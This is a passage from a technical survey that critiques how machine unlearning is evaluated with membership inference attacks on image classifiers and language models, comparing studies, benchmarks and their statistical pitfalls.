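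Tuning probably contributed too. Naderloui and colleagues searched for settings at which the unlearned network's accuracy matched the retrained network's on the retain, forget and test sets, but a real provider has no retrained network to compare with. They also report that the methods are very sensitive to their settings. When they used the CIFAR-10 settings on CIFAR-100 with one fewer unlearning step, the attack's TPR at 1% FPR rose to 24.5%.

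The published results don't separate the effect of memorisation from that of tuning. Running one implementation of U-LiRA on both heavily overfitted and better-trained networks, with the same tuning rule, would separate them. So far, the accuracy of up to 65% applies to the heavily overfitted networks. On better-trained networks, SCRUB hid the average deleted image fairly well but failed on the vulnerable ones, while ℓ1-sparse unlearning hid most of the vulnerable ones too.

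Sparse unlearning did worse on other measures. In the same mixed setting, RULI's second score distinguished the ℓ1-sparse network's outputs from the retrained network's 81.1% of the time, compared with 67.4% for SCRUB. Sparse unlearning also reduced accuracy on vulnerable images that nobody had asked to delete. The retrained network labelled 96.19% of them correctly, while the ℓ1-sparse network labelled only 45.10% correctly. This suggests that sparse unlearning hides deleted images partly by weakening the network's memory of unusual images in general.

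Other papers that report U-LiRA scores differ even more in design. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) used 50 starting networks with 40 forget sets each. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* tested whether networks still held information about a whole forgotten class. Its scores from three shadow networks ranged from 67.72% to 98.32%. A standard deviation estimated from three values is typically off by about half. Readers can cautiously compare U-LiRA scores within one of these papers, but not between them.

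### One cutoff for many images

RULI's TPR figures also have the pooling problem that Jälkö and colleagues found in LiRA. Naderloui and colleagues had only 30 scores per role, so they had to calculate the false-positive rate over all the target images together. Their 1% false-positive rate is therefore only an average across those images.

Suppose two images each have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under models that never saw them. After unlearning, the first image's scores center around 1 and the second's around 4, with the same spread. If the attacker flags an image whenever the logarithm of its likelihood ratio is above 1, the score cutoff is 1.5 for the first image and 2.25 for the second. The false-positive rate is then 6.7% for the first image and 1.2% for the second, so the 4% average isn't accurate for either.

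Jälkö and colleagues warn that this can distort conclusions about which of two training methods is more private. The same could happen with unlearning methods. GA+ and SCRUB may have the same average false-alarm rate of 1% but spread those false alarms over different images, so the comparison between 22.75% and 8.53% is less exact than it looks.

Jälkö and colleagues' remedy is to measure how many standard deviations each score lies from the image's average score under models that never saw it. This assumes Gaussian scores and would need two changes for unlearning. An evaluator would have to look for unusually low scores as well as high ones, and should take the average from held-out models. Jälkö and colleagues studied ordinary membership inference and did not compare unlearned with retrained models, so their results do not show how large the error in RULI's figures is.

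### A competition scored against retrained models

In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) instead compared unlearned and retrained models directly. They ran a public competition in late 2023 for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 1,121 teams entered. The task was to remove the influence of some people's photographs from a ResNet-18 that estimated age from faces. The forget set was about 2% of the training data, and no person's photographs were split between it and the rest of the data.

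The organisers scored forgetting by estimating $\varepsilon$, from the definition of approximate unlearning, separately for each deleted photograph. They collected the photograph's rescaled confidence from many unlearned models and as many retrained ones, then tried a large number of rules for telling the two groups apart. Some rules used one threshold and others flagged everything between two thresholds, because certain methods produced unusually narrow distributions that a single threshold would miss. For each rule, they computed

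$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\},$$

where FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of unlearned models that the rule misses. They kept the largest value, on the principle that unlearning has to withstand the strongest attack.

Suppose one rule flags 60% of the unlearned models and 10% of the retrained ones, and $\delta$ is negligible. The two terms are $\log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81$ and $\log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79$. The estimate is the larger, 1.79, which is the logarithm of six because flagged outputs are six times as common after unlearning as after retraining. A photograph gets full points if its $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, and each further step of 0.5 halves them, so this one would get an eighth. The organisers averaged the points over the forget set and reduced the result if the unlearned model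 was less accurate than the retrained one.

Choosing the best of many rules and scoring it on the same models raises $\hat\varepsilon$, even if the distributions are identical. The values are therefore more reliable for comparing methods than for measuring privacy. The organisers tried other versions of the test, including one that examined this overfitting, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

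The most thorough version used 1,024 models of each kind and 20 repetitions, which required 20,480 original and 20,480 retrained networks. Reusing one set of 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained networks across the repetitions gave similar scores and the same ranking. Starting every unlearning run from a single original network took even less compute, but it underrated Fanchuan, the winning team's method. The organisers suggest that Fanchuan adds no noise of its own, so starting from one network may not reproduce the variety of retrained models. The competition had used this single-network version, with 512 unlearning runs.

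The organisers acknowledge that approximate unlearning is pointless if testing it takes far more computation than retraining. Developers could test a method once and then rely on it for later requests, but only if its performance carries over to new data. The organisers tried the leading methods on a handwriting dataset with light retuning. Some still beat the older methods, but the organisers couldn't find good settings for Fanchuan in the small range they searched.

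The per-photograph values also varied widely within a single method. The organisers decided against scoring each method by its worst photograph, partly because many methods had similar worst cases. Their ranking therefore mostly reflects how a method performs on the rest of the forget set, whereas RULI's mixed setting tests the images most at risk.

### Where the rankings agree

Cadet and colleagues tested 18 methods, including seven of the competition entries under new names. They ranked the methods by how close a shared-rule attack came to random guessing across nine combinations of dataset and network, and several methods tied.

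| Competition entry | Place in the competition | Rank under the shared-rule attack |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-Contrast-Strengthen (Fanchuan) | 1 | 5 |
| Masked-Small-Gradients | 2 | 1 |
| Confuse-Finetune-Weaken | 3 | 2 |
| Prune-Reinitialize-Match-Quantize | 4 | 3 |
| Convolution-Transpose | 5 | 1 |
| Knowledge-Distillation-Entropy | 6 | 2 |
| Repeated-Noise-Injection | 7 | 2 |

The two rankings have a rank correlation of about −0.2, which for seven methods means no detectable agreement. This doesn't prove that shared-rule and per-example tests rank methods differently, because the competition also used different data and included accuracy in its score. All seven methods were among the best of more than a thousand entries, so the real differences between them may be small.

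Ranking unlearning methods by attack accuracy alone can hide a large loss of test accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, Masked-Small-Gradients reduced the shared-rule attack's accuracy to exactly 50%, but its own test accuracy was 38%, compared with 55% for the retrained network. Convolution-Transpose did almost as well against the attack and kept test accuracy at 53%.

Fine-tuning's ranking differed even more between the studies, and it depends heavily on how carefully researchers tune the method. Fine-tuning had the lowest forgetting score of all in the competition organisers' comparison, where they ran it for one epoch with fixed settings. Cadet and colleagues, who tried 300 settings for every method, ranked it joint third under the shared-rule attack.

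The studies agree better about SCRUB. The organisers gave it a low forgetting score, below several of the entries, which fits its middling place in Cadet and colleagues' ranking. The studies also agree about the weakest methods. CF-k did little in Hayes and colleagues' tests and came near the bottom of Cadet and colleagues' ranking.

Part of the disagreement over how good methods rank may come from mixing two aims. The competition measured how closely a method matches retraining, while Cadet and colleagues measured how well it hides deleted images from someone who has only the unlearned model. Naderloui and colleagues measured both on the same networks and found that ℓ1-sparse unlearning was better at hiding vulnerable images, while SCRUB was closer to retraining.

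Convolution-Transpose and Masked-Small-Gradients have the strongest record under both kinds of attack, since they also resisted U-LiRA. The evidence for Convolution-Transpose comes from Cadet and colleagues' implementation, because the competition organisers could not reproduce that entry. Cadet and colleagues deleted random images and reported accuracy averaged over them, and Naderloui and colleagues attacked neither method. These results therefore do not show whether either method would protect the vulnerable images on which SCRUB failed.

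## Per-example tests on fine-tuned language models

Per-example tests require many models trained with and without the data in question, so researchers first ran them on small image classifiers. Language models take far more computation to train, but most of it usually goes into the first of two stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text. In *fine-tuning*, the developer trains it a little more on a small dataset, such as questions with good answers. Unlearning researchers also use "fine-tuning" for the method that trains a model further on the retain set alone, which papers on language models often call gradient descent on the retain set.

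To test only the fine-tuning data, an evaluator can start every shadow model from the same pre-trained model. Hayes and colleagues did this with PaLM 2 S, a Google language model from 2023. Their largest fine-tuning runs made 15 passes over 1,300 examples in batches of 64, which is only about 300 weight updates. Testing pre-training data this way would require repeating pre-training for every shadow model.

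The shortcut also makes the attack stronger. Fine-tuned shadow models share their starting weights, and in the PaLM 2 experiment they also shared the retained data, so only the order of the examples varied. Their losses on any one example should vary less as a result, which makes a small remaining trace of that example easier to detect. This setup suits a developer who wants to know whether unlearning matches retraining, because the developer has the retained data. An outsider who had to guess what else was in the dataset would probably detect the trace less reliably.

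### Strings, facts and false answers

The base dataset, LIMA, contains 1,000 prompts with high-quality responses from community forums and Stack Exchange. Hayes and colleagues added 300 examples of their own, in three groups of 100. They confirmed that the fine-tuned model had memorised all 300 by checking that it completed the expected response to each prompt when it always chose the most likely next token.

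| Added examples | Typical content | U-LiRA's accuracy as unlearning went on |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Random letters and digits | Lowest after the second pass, then back up to its starting level by the tenth |
| Invented personal facts | Jane Doe earns $68,170 a year | Fell slowly, still near 80% after ten passes |
| False answers | The moon is made of cheddar cheese and cardboard | Fell slowly, never below 80% |

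The researchers fine-tuned 20 models on LIMA plus all 300 examples, and 20 on LIMA alone. They then unlearned one group at a time from each of the first 20 models, with ten passes of either gradient ascent on the forget set (NegGrad) or gradient descent on the retain set. They left out SCRUB because it was not designed for text generation. This description implies 120 unlearning runs (20 models × three groups × two methods). The paper counts 2,400 models because it also multiplies by the 20 models trained on LIMA alone.

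For each group and method, ten unlearned models and ten LIMA-only models served as shadow models, and the other ten of each kind were the targets. U-LiRA made one guess per target model for each of the 100 examples, based on the loss on that example.

That gives 2,000 guesses per setting, but they come from only 20 target models. An accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of under one point if the guesses were independent, and about nine points if the guesses about each model were all right or all wrong together. Even with the larger error, 80% is well above chance.

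The slow decline for facts and false answers may simply be because the unlearning was too gentle. For images, Hayes and colleagues searched over learning rates for each method, but for PaLM 2 they report one rate per method. More passes or a higher rate might have brought the attack below 80%. But stronger unlearning also risks overshooting, as happened with the random strings, whose losses rose above the level for never-seen strings after the second pass and kept rising.

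Hayes and colleagues describe the strings as successfully unlearned at that second pass, but they also write that neither method successfully unlearned any samples. Accuracy therefore probably dipped a long way without reaching 50%.

### What the comparison models had not seen

Removing the invented facts should produce a model like one trained on LIMA, the strings and the false answers. The comparison models had trained on LIMA alone and had not gone through any unlearning. Naderloui and colleagues' objection to U-LiRA therefore applies here, though it mostly didn't apply to the image experiments.

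The effect could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained on LIMA alone have an average loss of 3.0 on one of the facts. Models also trained on the strings and the false answers have an average loss of 2.6, because the false answers made them assign higher probability to short replies. The standard deviation is 0.2 in both cases. An attacker with a threshold at 2.8 would tell the two kinds of model apart 84% of the time, so full retraining would fail this test even though neither kind was trained on the fact.

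This can't explain the whole result. The model had memorised the facts, so their losses started far below the never-seen level and rose towards it slowly, as one would expect if traces remained. But it does make the last part of that rise hard to interpret. Hayes and colleagues did not report running U-LiRA on models retrained on everything except the forget set, a control that would have shown how much of the 80% came from the comparison.

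The rise after the second pass on random strings has a similar problem. Hayes and colleagues suspect that, in a related experiment, the model was learning to give *any* random string a high loss. If that also happened here, unseen random strings would get a high loss too, and an outsider with only the unlearned model could not use high loss to pick out the deleted strings. A developer could still see that the model no longer resembled a retrained one. The rise is therefore good evidence that unlearning failed to match retraining, but weaker evidence that the deleted strings became exposed again.

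It also affects the comparison between attacks. Hayes and colleagues report a large gap between U-LiRA and a logistic regression on losses, as they had on images. But the logistic regression learned to separate forget-set examples from test examples. If it did so within one unlearned model, as it had on images, its task differed from that of U-LiRA, which separated unlearned models from LIMA-only ones. On CIFAR-10 both attacks had the same task, so the image result shows more clearly that rules shared across examples miss leakage.

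### Unlearning with the attack in view

Hayes and colleagues gave each random string its own stopping point to try to defeat U-LiRA, but its accuracy still exceeded 75%. They ended the whole run once more than half of the strings had reached their stopping points, because after that most strings would have had losses so high that identifying them was trivial.

The underlying method is NegGrad in the text but gradient descent on the retain set in a figure caption. Only NegGrad makes sense, since training on the retain set alone never puts forget-set strings in a batch.

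A real provider could hardly use this procedure, because the stopping points came from models that had never trained on the strings. The experiment therefore gave unlearning an advantage it was unlikely to have in practice.

Many strings kept losing probability after the procedure stopped unlearning them, and it had no way to raise their probability again. A version that lowered the loss on strings whose probability had fallen too far might do better, but it would require training the model on data that someone had asked to have forgotten. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against stopping rules for individual examples than against correction in general.

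### Audit texts with the wrong label

In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024, published at ICML 2025), Du, Wang and colleagues applied U-LiRA's statistics to different examples. They criticise evaluators for picking audit texts at random. Because texts overlap a great deal, a model that generalises well may treat a new text almost as if it had trained on it. They call this "false memory", and it can leave an attack unable to separate members from non-members even before unlearning.

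Their test, U-LiRA+, therefore uses texts with deliberately wrong labels. A film review that says "I love this movie so much!" might carry the label "negative". As with the cat labelled "chair", only a model that trained on the example would give that answer. The audit goes as follows:

1. Draw a set of audit texts and give each the wrong label.
2. Choose half of them at random, add them to the training data, train the model and then unlearn them.
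3. Run U-LiRA on that model for every audit text.
4. Report the share of unlearned texts caught when only 0.1% of the unseen ones raise a false alarm.

The test uses the same unlearned model for both halves of the audit set, so the attacker can't succeed just by detecting that a model has been through unlearning. But the shadow models for unseen texts are still plain retrained models, and in this design their mismatch with the unlearned model could easily weaken the attack.

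Du and colleagues tested the open language models Pythia-1.4b and OPT-1.3b. Because the models might already have been trained on any public dataset, they built two synthetic ones, SynthPAI-age and SynthPAI-inc, from comments written by GPT-4-based agents. The model has to classify each commenter as young or old in the first dataset, and as having a low or high income in the second. They chose classification because they considered membership inference poorly defined for text generation.

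They compared retraining with four approximate methods. One was gradient ascent, and another pushed the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original model's, much like the last term in SCRUB. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of answers the model should avoid. The *task vector* method trains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. By default, the forget set was 1% of the training data.

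Gradient ascent on OPT-1.3b with the age dataset gives the clearest comparison. On randomly chosen comments, U-LiRA detected 21.01% before unlearning and 1.63% afterwards, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On mislabelled comments, U-LiRA+ still detected 17.23% after unlearning. Across all settings, the approximate methods left much more text detectable than retraining did. Du and colleagues' main claim is that over 70% of unlearned texts remained detectable with an error rate below 0.1%, which evidently describes their worst cases.

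The false-positive rate warrants some caution. At the same 1% ratio, another of their experiments on the age dataset audited 64 texts. If the audit discussed here used a similar number and half were unseen, a single false alarm would give a rate of about 3%. A rate of 0.1% would then have to come from pooling many models or from relying on the shape of the fitted curves.

### Whether mislabelled comments stand for ordinary text

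Du and colleagues' example supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that U-LiRA greatly overestimates how well unlearning works. Before unlearning, U-LiRA detected 21.01% of the random comments, about 210 times the rate expected from guessing, so it was sensitive enough to show a drop. The fall to 1.63% suggests that gradient ascent hid most ordinary comments, but it did much less to hide the mislabelled ones. The results for the two kinds of comment could both be accurate, since they describe different texts.

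The relevant figure depends on what the text contains. A phone number is like a mislabelled comment in that nothing else in the training data would let a model guess it. A remark about the weather is much more like the random comments. For someone worried about the phone number, 17.23% is the more relevant figure. Aerni and colleagues made the general case for testing privacy on such examples. But 17.23% would mislead a provider trying to estimate how many of its users' comments an attacker could identify.

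A wrong label is still an odd substitute for a secret. With two possible labels, raising the loss on the wrong one pushes the model towards the right one, which a model trained without the comment would also give, so unlearning only has to stop in time. Raising the loss on a generated phone number spreads probability over many other continuations, which may not be the ones a retrained model would be likely to produce. The sensitive part of a comment also isn't usually its label. The PaLM 2 examples of invented salaries are closer to what people would want removed, though Hayes and colleagues had the weaker comparison.

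### Seven tokens from Wikipedia

Naderloui and colleagues applied RULI to text generation. They avoided both problems by drawing the reference for unseen text from models that had been through unlearning and by using random passages as targets. They fine-tuned two small models, GPT2-small and Pythia-70m, on 15,000 records from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The targets were 1,000 random sequences of seven tokens, each following a passage from the dataset's test portion. After five ordinary epochs on the training data, the models trained for two more epochs to continue each passage with its target. The memorisation was therefore deliberate, and few Wikipedia phrases would get this much targeted training in normal fine-tuning.

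For unlearning, the researchers used NPO and GA+GDR. GA+GDR combines gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the remaining data. NPO lowers the model's confidence in the forgotten sequences relative to a frozen copy of the original model, and the researchers paired it with training on the remaining data as well. This training was meant to protect the model's general performance. They then made two further passes over the remaining data.

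The researchers trained 60 shadow models and attacked 250 unlearned and 250 never-seen sequences. In the worst case, RULI identified 54% of the unlearned sequences (about 135) at a false-positive rate of 1%, which means it misclassified two or three of the never-seen ones. Pythia-70m generally leaked more than GPT2-small, especially after GA+GDR.

A shared-rule attack on the same sequences did worse for both models and both unlearning methods, in accuracy and in TPR at 1% FPR. This comparison is fairer than the one on PaLM 2 because both attacks had to separate deleted from never-seen sequences after unlearning. The gap probably has the same cause as it does for photographs, since a stock phrase has a low loss in almost any model and an obscure surname has a high one.

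Naderloui and colleagues checked that wording alone didn't reveal which sequences had been unlearned. Exact matches between the unlearned and never-seen sequences were rare, at 2% or less, but the two groups shared on average 54.3% of their individual tokens. Random assignment to the groups is a stronger safeguard than this overlap. Wikipedia text is common in pre-training data, so the model may have seen some "never-seen" sequences before fine-tuning. This applies to both groups equally and shouldn't favour the attack, but it means the result concerns removing the effect of fine-tuning, not everything the model knew about a passage.

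The 54% is far above the 7% that RULI reached on random CIFAR-10 images after a similar method. Text may be harder to unlearn, but the extra passes on the targets make the two figures hard to compare. In the matching game, RULI distinguished Pythia-70m's unlearned outputs from retrained ones with up to 90% accuracy, on 200 sequences of each kind.

### An attacker who remembers the old model

A user of a commercial service may have queried the model both before and after a deletion. Du and colleagues built attacks for this case too. The simplest one flags a text if the model's score on it changed by a large amount. On Pythia-1.4b with 64 audited texts, they counted how many unlearned texts this attack found before making a second mistake. With the ordinary loss as the score, it found 27.55 on average when the developer had fully retrained the model, and between 4.7 and 10.1 after the approximate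 methods.

Retraining did worst because the original model had been trained on the text and the retrained one had not, so the change between them was large. With a different score the order reversed, and the attack found 21.75 texts after NPO but only 4.45 after retraining. An attack that can succeed against perfect deletion does not measure forgetting, though it is a real risk to the person who requested the deletion.

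Someone with the model's weights from before and after unlearning can also recover part of the removed text. Du and colleagues removed one text from a model fine-tuned on 1,000 texts, then searched for a text whose unlearning would have produced the observed change in weights. By a standard measure of word overlap, they recovered 66% to 82% of the text for Pythia-1.4b and 15% to 47% for OPT-1.3b, depending on the dataset and unlearning method.

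In *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare 21 attacks and defences on ten models. They find that attacks designed for other deep networks also work on language models after some adaptation. Their membership attacks on deleted data use the models from before and after unlearning, so they don't test whether U-LiRA's results hold on larger or newer models.

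### When testing is cheap, so is retraining

The five models in these experiments date from 2019 to 2023, and four have at most 1.4 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't clearly predict the outcome, since the smaller of Naderloui and colleagues' two models leaked more. How often a text is repeated in training may matter more. PaLM 2 was trained on each added example 15 times, and the researchers checked that it had memorised them all. A person's message that appears once in a large training run would affect the model much less, and these experiments don't show whether approximate unlearning would remove that effect.

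Naderloui and colleagues warn that per-example attacks may be impractical for production-scale models and that membership tests may not capture everything such models leak. A more basic difficulty, even for small fine-tuning jobs, is that a developer with enough compute to train dozens of shadow models can also fine-tune the pre-trained model again without the deleted data. This removes all the influence the data had through fine-tuning, and the developer needs no attack to confirm it.

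In the PaLM 2 experiment, some approximate unlearning runs saved only about a third of the computation needed for retraining. Retraining without one group would have taken 15 passes over 1,200 examples. Gradient descent took ten passes over the same examples and left the facts and false answers detectable. Gradient ascent used much less computation, with ten passes over 100 examples, but it failed too.

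A developer might still want approximate unlearning for fine-tuned models if deletion requests arrived every day or the fine-tuning dataset were very large. Otherwise, these experiments are mainly useful as preparation for unlearning pre-training data, where retraining is impractical. In that setting, the evaluator can no longer start every shadow model from the same pre-trained model, which is what made the shadow models practical to train.

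## What membership tests can detect in large pre-trained language models

An evaluator who can't train shadow models for pre-training data has to use attacks that need one extra model or none. These attacks often score near chance on a large language model even before unlearning, so a chance score afterwards doesn't show whether the model has forgotten the data.

### The score before unlearning

The table shows made-up AUC values for two attacks on the same forget set. A model retrained without the forget set would score 0.50 under both.

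| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Strong attack | 0.75 | 0.70 |

An evaluator who saw only the weak attack's score of 0.51 would probably pass the method, but under the strong attack, unlearning removed only a fifth of the attacker's advantage. The missing control is the attack's score on the original model, shown in the first column. It requires no extra models because the evaluator already has the original. Kurmanji and colleagues' attack on celebrity photographs fails this control, since it scored about the same on the original model as on the retrained one.

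If an attack scores at chance on the original model, either the attack is weak or the model holds very little information about those texts. In the second case, there was hardly anything to remove. That is good for the people concerned, but it isn't evidence that the unlearning method works. Only a stronger attack can help distinguish the two cases.

### Three cheap scores

Suppose the model under test was trained on the invented sentence "The clinic on Mill Road moved to Harwich in 1987", and a second model, the *reference model*, was not. Each word counts as one token. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a loss of 7 means a probability of about 1 in 1,100.

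| | The | clinic | on | Mill | Road | moved | to | Harwich | in | 1987 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.40 |
| Reference model | 1.5 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 3.60 |

The simplest score is the mean loss, 3.40. The second subtracts the reference model's loss, which gives 3.40 − 3.60 = −0.20. The third, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probability of only the least likely k% of tokens. With k at 20, those tokens are "Harwich" and "Mill", and the score is −(7.0 + 6.5)/2 = −6.75. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K% Prob on the hypothesis that unseen text is more likely to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. The unlearning benchmark MUSE uses this score.

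Suppose the model never trained on the stock sentence "Thank you for your order and we will reply soon". Both models give it a mean loss of 1.8, and its two least likely words have an average loss of 3.9. By mean loss and by Min-K% Prob, it looks more like training data than the sentence about the clinic. Only the reference score ranks them correctly, with 0 for the stock sentence and −0.20 for the clinic sentence. Min-K% Prob leaves out the easy words but still applies one threshold to every text, so it is a population-level attack and has the same weakness as the shared thresholds on photographs. The reference score corrects for how hard each text is, but with a single reference model it can't measure how much that text's loss varies between training runs.

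### Near chance on the Pile

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested these three scores and two others on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public text collection with an official test set, so members and non-members came from the same sources. On the 12-billion-parameter model, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.517 on Wikipedia text, and the reference score had 0.579. No attack exceeded 0.6 on any source except GitHub, where the best reached about 0.7.

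Duan and colleagues proposed two explanations for the attacks' weak performance. The first is that developers train on an enormous dataset and go through it about once, so each text has little effect on the model. In a separate set of models trained for varying numbers of epochs, the attacks did better the more often the data was repeated. The second is that non-members often resemble members, because ordinary text repeats itself. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia passages also appeared in the training data. When Duan and colleagues kept only the non-members with at most 20% overlap, the loss attack's AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666. They stress that this is no longer a fair membership test, since it selects non-members for being unlike the training data. GitHub fits the second explanation badly, because it had the highest overlap of any source,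 76.9%, yet was the easiest to attack.

The blurred line between members and non-members is a problem for unlearning no matter how good the attack is. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a lightly edited copy can preserve sensitive information without matching the original string. A provider who deletes one copy of a letter but misses an edited one could pass a membership test on the original wording while the model still retains the letter's contents.

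Duan and colleagues did not run LiRA, which they thought would require too much compute at this scale. Their results therefore left open whether the models held little information or the attacks were too weak to detect it.

### LiRA with thousands of language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) partly settled this question in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They pre-trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web text. The largest training sets had about 50 million examples. For most attacks they used 128 reference models, which serve as shadow models.

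LiRA clearly beat chance, so the earlier failure was partly due to weak attacks, but it still didn't perform very well. Among models trained once on the amount of data usually recommended for their size, the highest AUC was 0.699, at 85 million parameters, and the billion-parameter model scored 0.553. Scores didn't fall consistently as models grew, and when every model trained on the same amount of data, the larger ones leaked more, so these results don't show that bigger models are safer.

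On a 140-million-parameter model, LiRA's AUC rose from 0.594 with four reference models to 0.678 with 64, but barely changed between 128 and 256. Repeating the training data raised it more. For a model of the same design trained on only about 524,000 examples, the AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three. The fine-tuned models in earlier unlearning experiments had seen their target texts many times, which is probably a large part of why the attacks on them worked so well.

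LiRA's results for individual texts are also less stable than the averages suggest. The researchers attacked about 16.8 million texts, each in roughly 64 models that had trained on it. LiRA recognised members with an average probability of 0.543, and for a typical text this probability had a standard deviation of 0.143 between models. It therefore classified many texts as members in one model and non-members in another. In another experiment, 287 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked most likely to be members had never been in the training data. If a text's score falls after unlearning, a developer with one model can't easily tell whether unlearning caused the fall or the original score was due to chance.

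A high score on a membership test didn't mean the model would recite the text, either. None of the 713 real members in that top 1,000 could be extracted with any meaningful probability, and extracting the most exposed one would have taken over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Tests that detect the date

Some papers had reported much better results than Duan and colleagues, usually by taking members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. Duan and colleagues tried this split on Wikipedia with the same 12-billion-parameter model.

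| Attack | AUC, same period | AUC, non-members from August 2023 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Loss relative to a reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.719 |

The model and the attacks were unchanged. New articles contain new names and topics, which are harder for any older model to predict, so much of the higher score comes from the date of the text.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" classifiers, which look only at the text and never query a model. These beat the best reported attack on eight published datasets for evaluating membership attacks. On WikiMIA, a Wikipedia dataset split by date, a blind classifier that counted words identified 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best attack that used the model. Text can differ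 measurably even one month apart, as arXiv papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker for a conference deadline in March.

This doesn't prove that the attacks extracted nothing from the models. It means that those datasets can't show whether they did.

A shift like this can make unlearning look either less or more effective than it was, and the attack's score before unlearning won't reveal the problem. Suppose the forget set is news from 2019 and the never-seen texts are from 2024. An attack might have an AUC of 0.80 both before and after unlearning, which looks like a complete failure. But a model retrained without the forget set would also have a higher loss on the 2024 news, so the attack might have nearly the same AUC on it. Alternatively, a method could raise the loss on all news from 2019 and bring the AUC down to 0.50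 without removing anything specific to the deleted articles. A blind classifier takes little compute and is a useful first check. Running the attack on a retrained model, where one exists, is better because it also detects differences that a word count misses.

### Benchmarks that control for the shift

With these checks in place, attacks that need little compute still do poorly on pre-training data in 2026. *CheckMIABench* (2026) takes a checkpoint saved late in the first pass through the data, treats texts used before that point as members and texts used after it as non-members, and runs blind classifiers to look for differences between the two groups. It reports limited success for current attacks on Pythia, but says they may work on some subsets.

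*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training data. The researchers matched members and non-members in wording and, where they could, in date and quality. A blind word-count classifier then had an average AUC of 0.50, which is chance level. The best attacks averaged 0.68 across all stages of training, and Min-K% Prob averaged 0.57 on pre-training data. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed some AUCs by as much as 0.42, far more than the signal the attacks were supposed to measure.

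Even these modest scores may be slightly too high, because Shi and colleagues discarded non-members that shared too many 13-word sequences with the training data. Duan and colleagues had found that a similar filter, with shorter sequences, made the attacks look much better. A word-count classifier wouldn't detect the difference such a filter creates between members and non-members.

It's unclear whether newer attacks work better on pre-training data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) presents an attack that needs only one reference model and one pass through each model per text, but tests it on models fine-tuned for three epochs on the target data.

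### A coin flip for each document

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. The Allen Institute trained the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a final stage called *mid-training*. Banaei and colleagues repeated the mid-training from the released checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the chunks with documents of their own. These came from 7,814 pairs matched in source, length and difficulty, with one document from each pair chosen by coin flip. The institute's model is therefore almost exactly what theirs would have been without the added documents.

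The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before. One document from each pair was then added to the training data once. Attacks without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance (0.5), while using the institute's model as the reference gave an AUC of 0.767. So training on a document once leaves a trace that attacks without a reference model largely miss. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the attack with this reference caught only 3.8% of the added documents.

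Detection was low partly because the test used one threshold for all sources. Training on some arXiv papers made other arXiv papers, which the model had not trained on, easier to predict by 0.042 per token. Training on a particular paper made that paper easier to predict by only a further 0.023. Using a separate threshold for each source raised detection from 3.8% to 16.5%, and also standardising the evidence token by token raised it to 31.4%. Banaei and colleagues added both refinements after setting their original plan, so these figures need confirmation. Still, they suggest that an attacker could use information that the average loss, which LiRA used in the 2025 experiments, doesn't capture.

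Repeated documents were far easier to detect. The researchers added some arXiv papers up to 32 times, and the attack began to identify most of them at between four and eight copies. The effect of a document faded as training continued, and those added in the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of mid-training. An unlearning method that trains further on the retain set may owe some of its apparent success to this fading, so a fair comparison would give the original model the same amount of further training on data that excludes the forget set.

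These results cover one small model and one stage of training. The added documents also started at the beginning of the model's context window, which made them easier to detect than text in the middle of a chunk.

### Testing many documents together

Evidence too weak to show that a model trained on one particular document can add up across many documents. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that membership inference works on language models only when the tester has several documents. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. When the reference was the checkpoint from before mid-training, the test needed 87 pairs.

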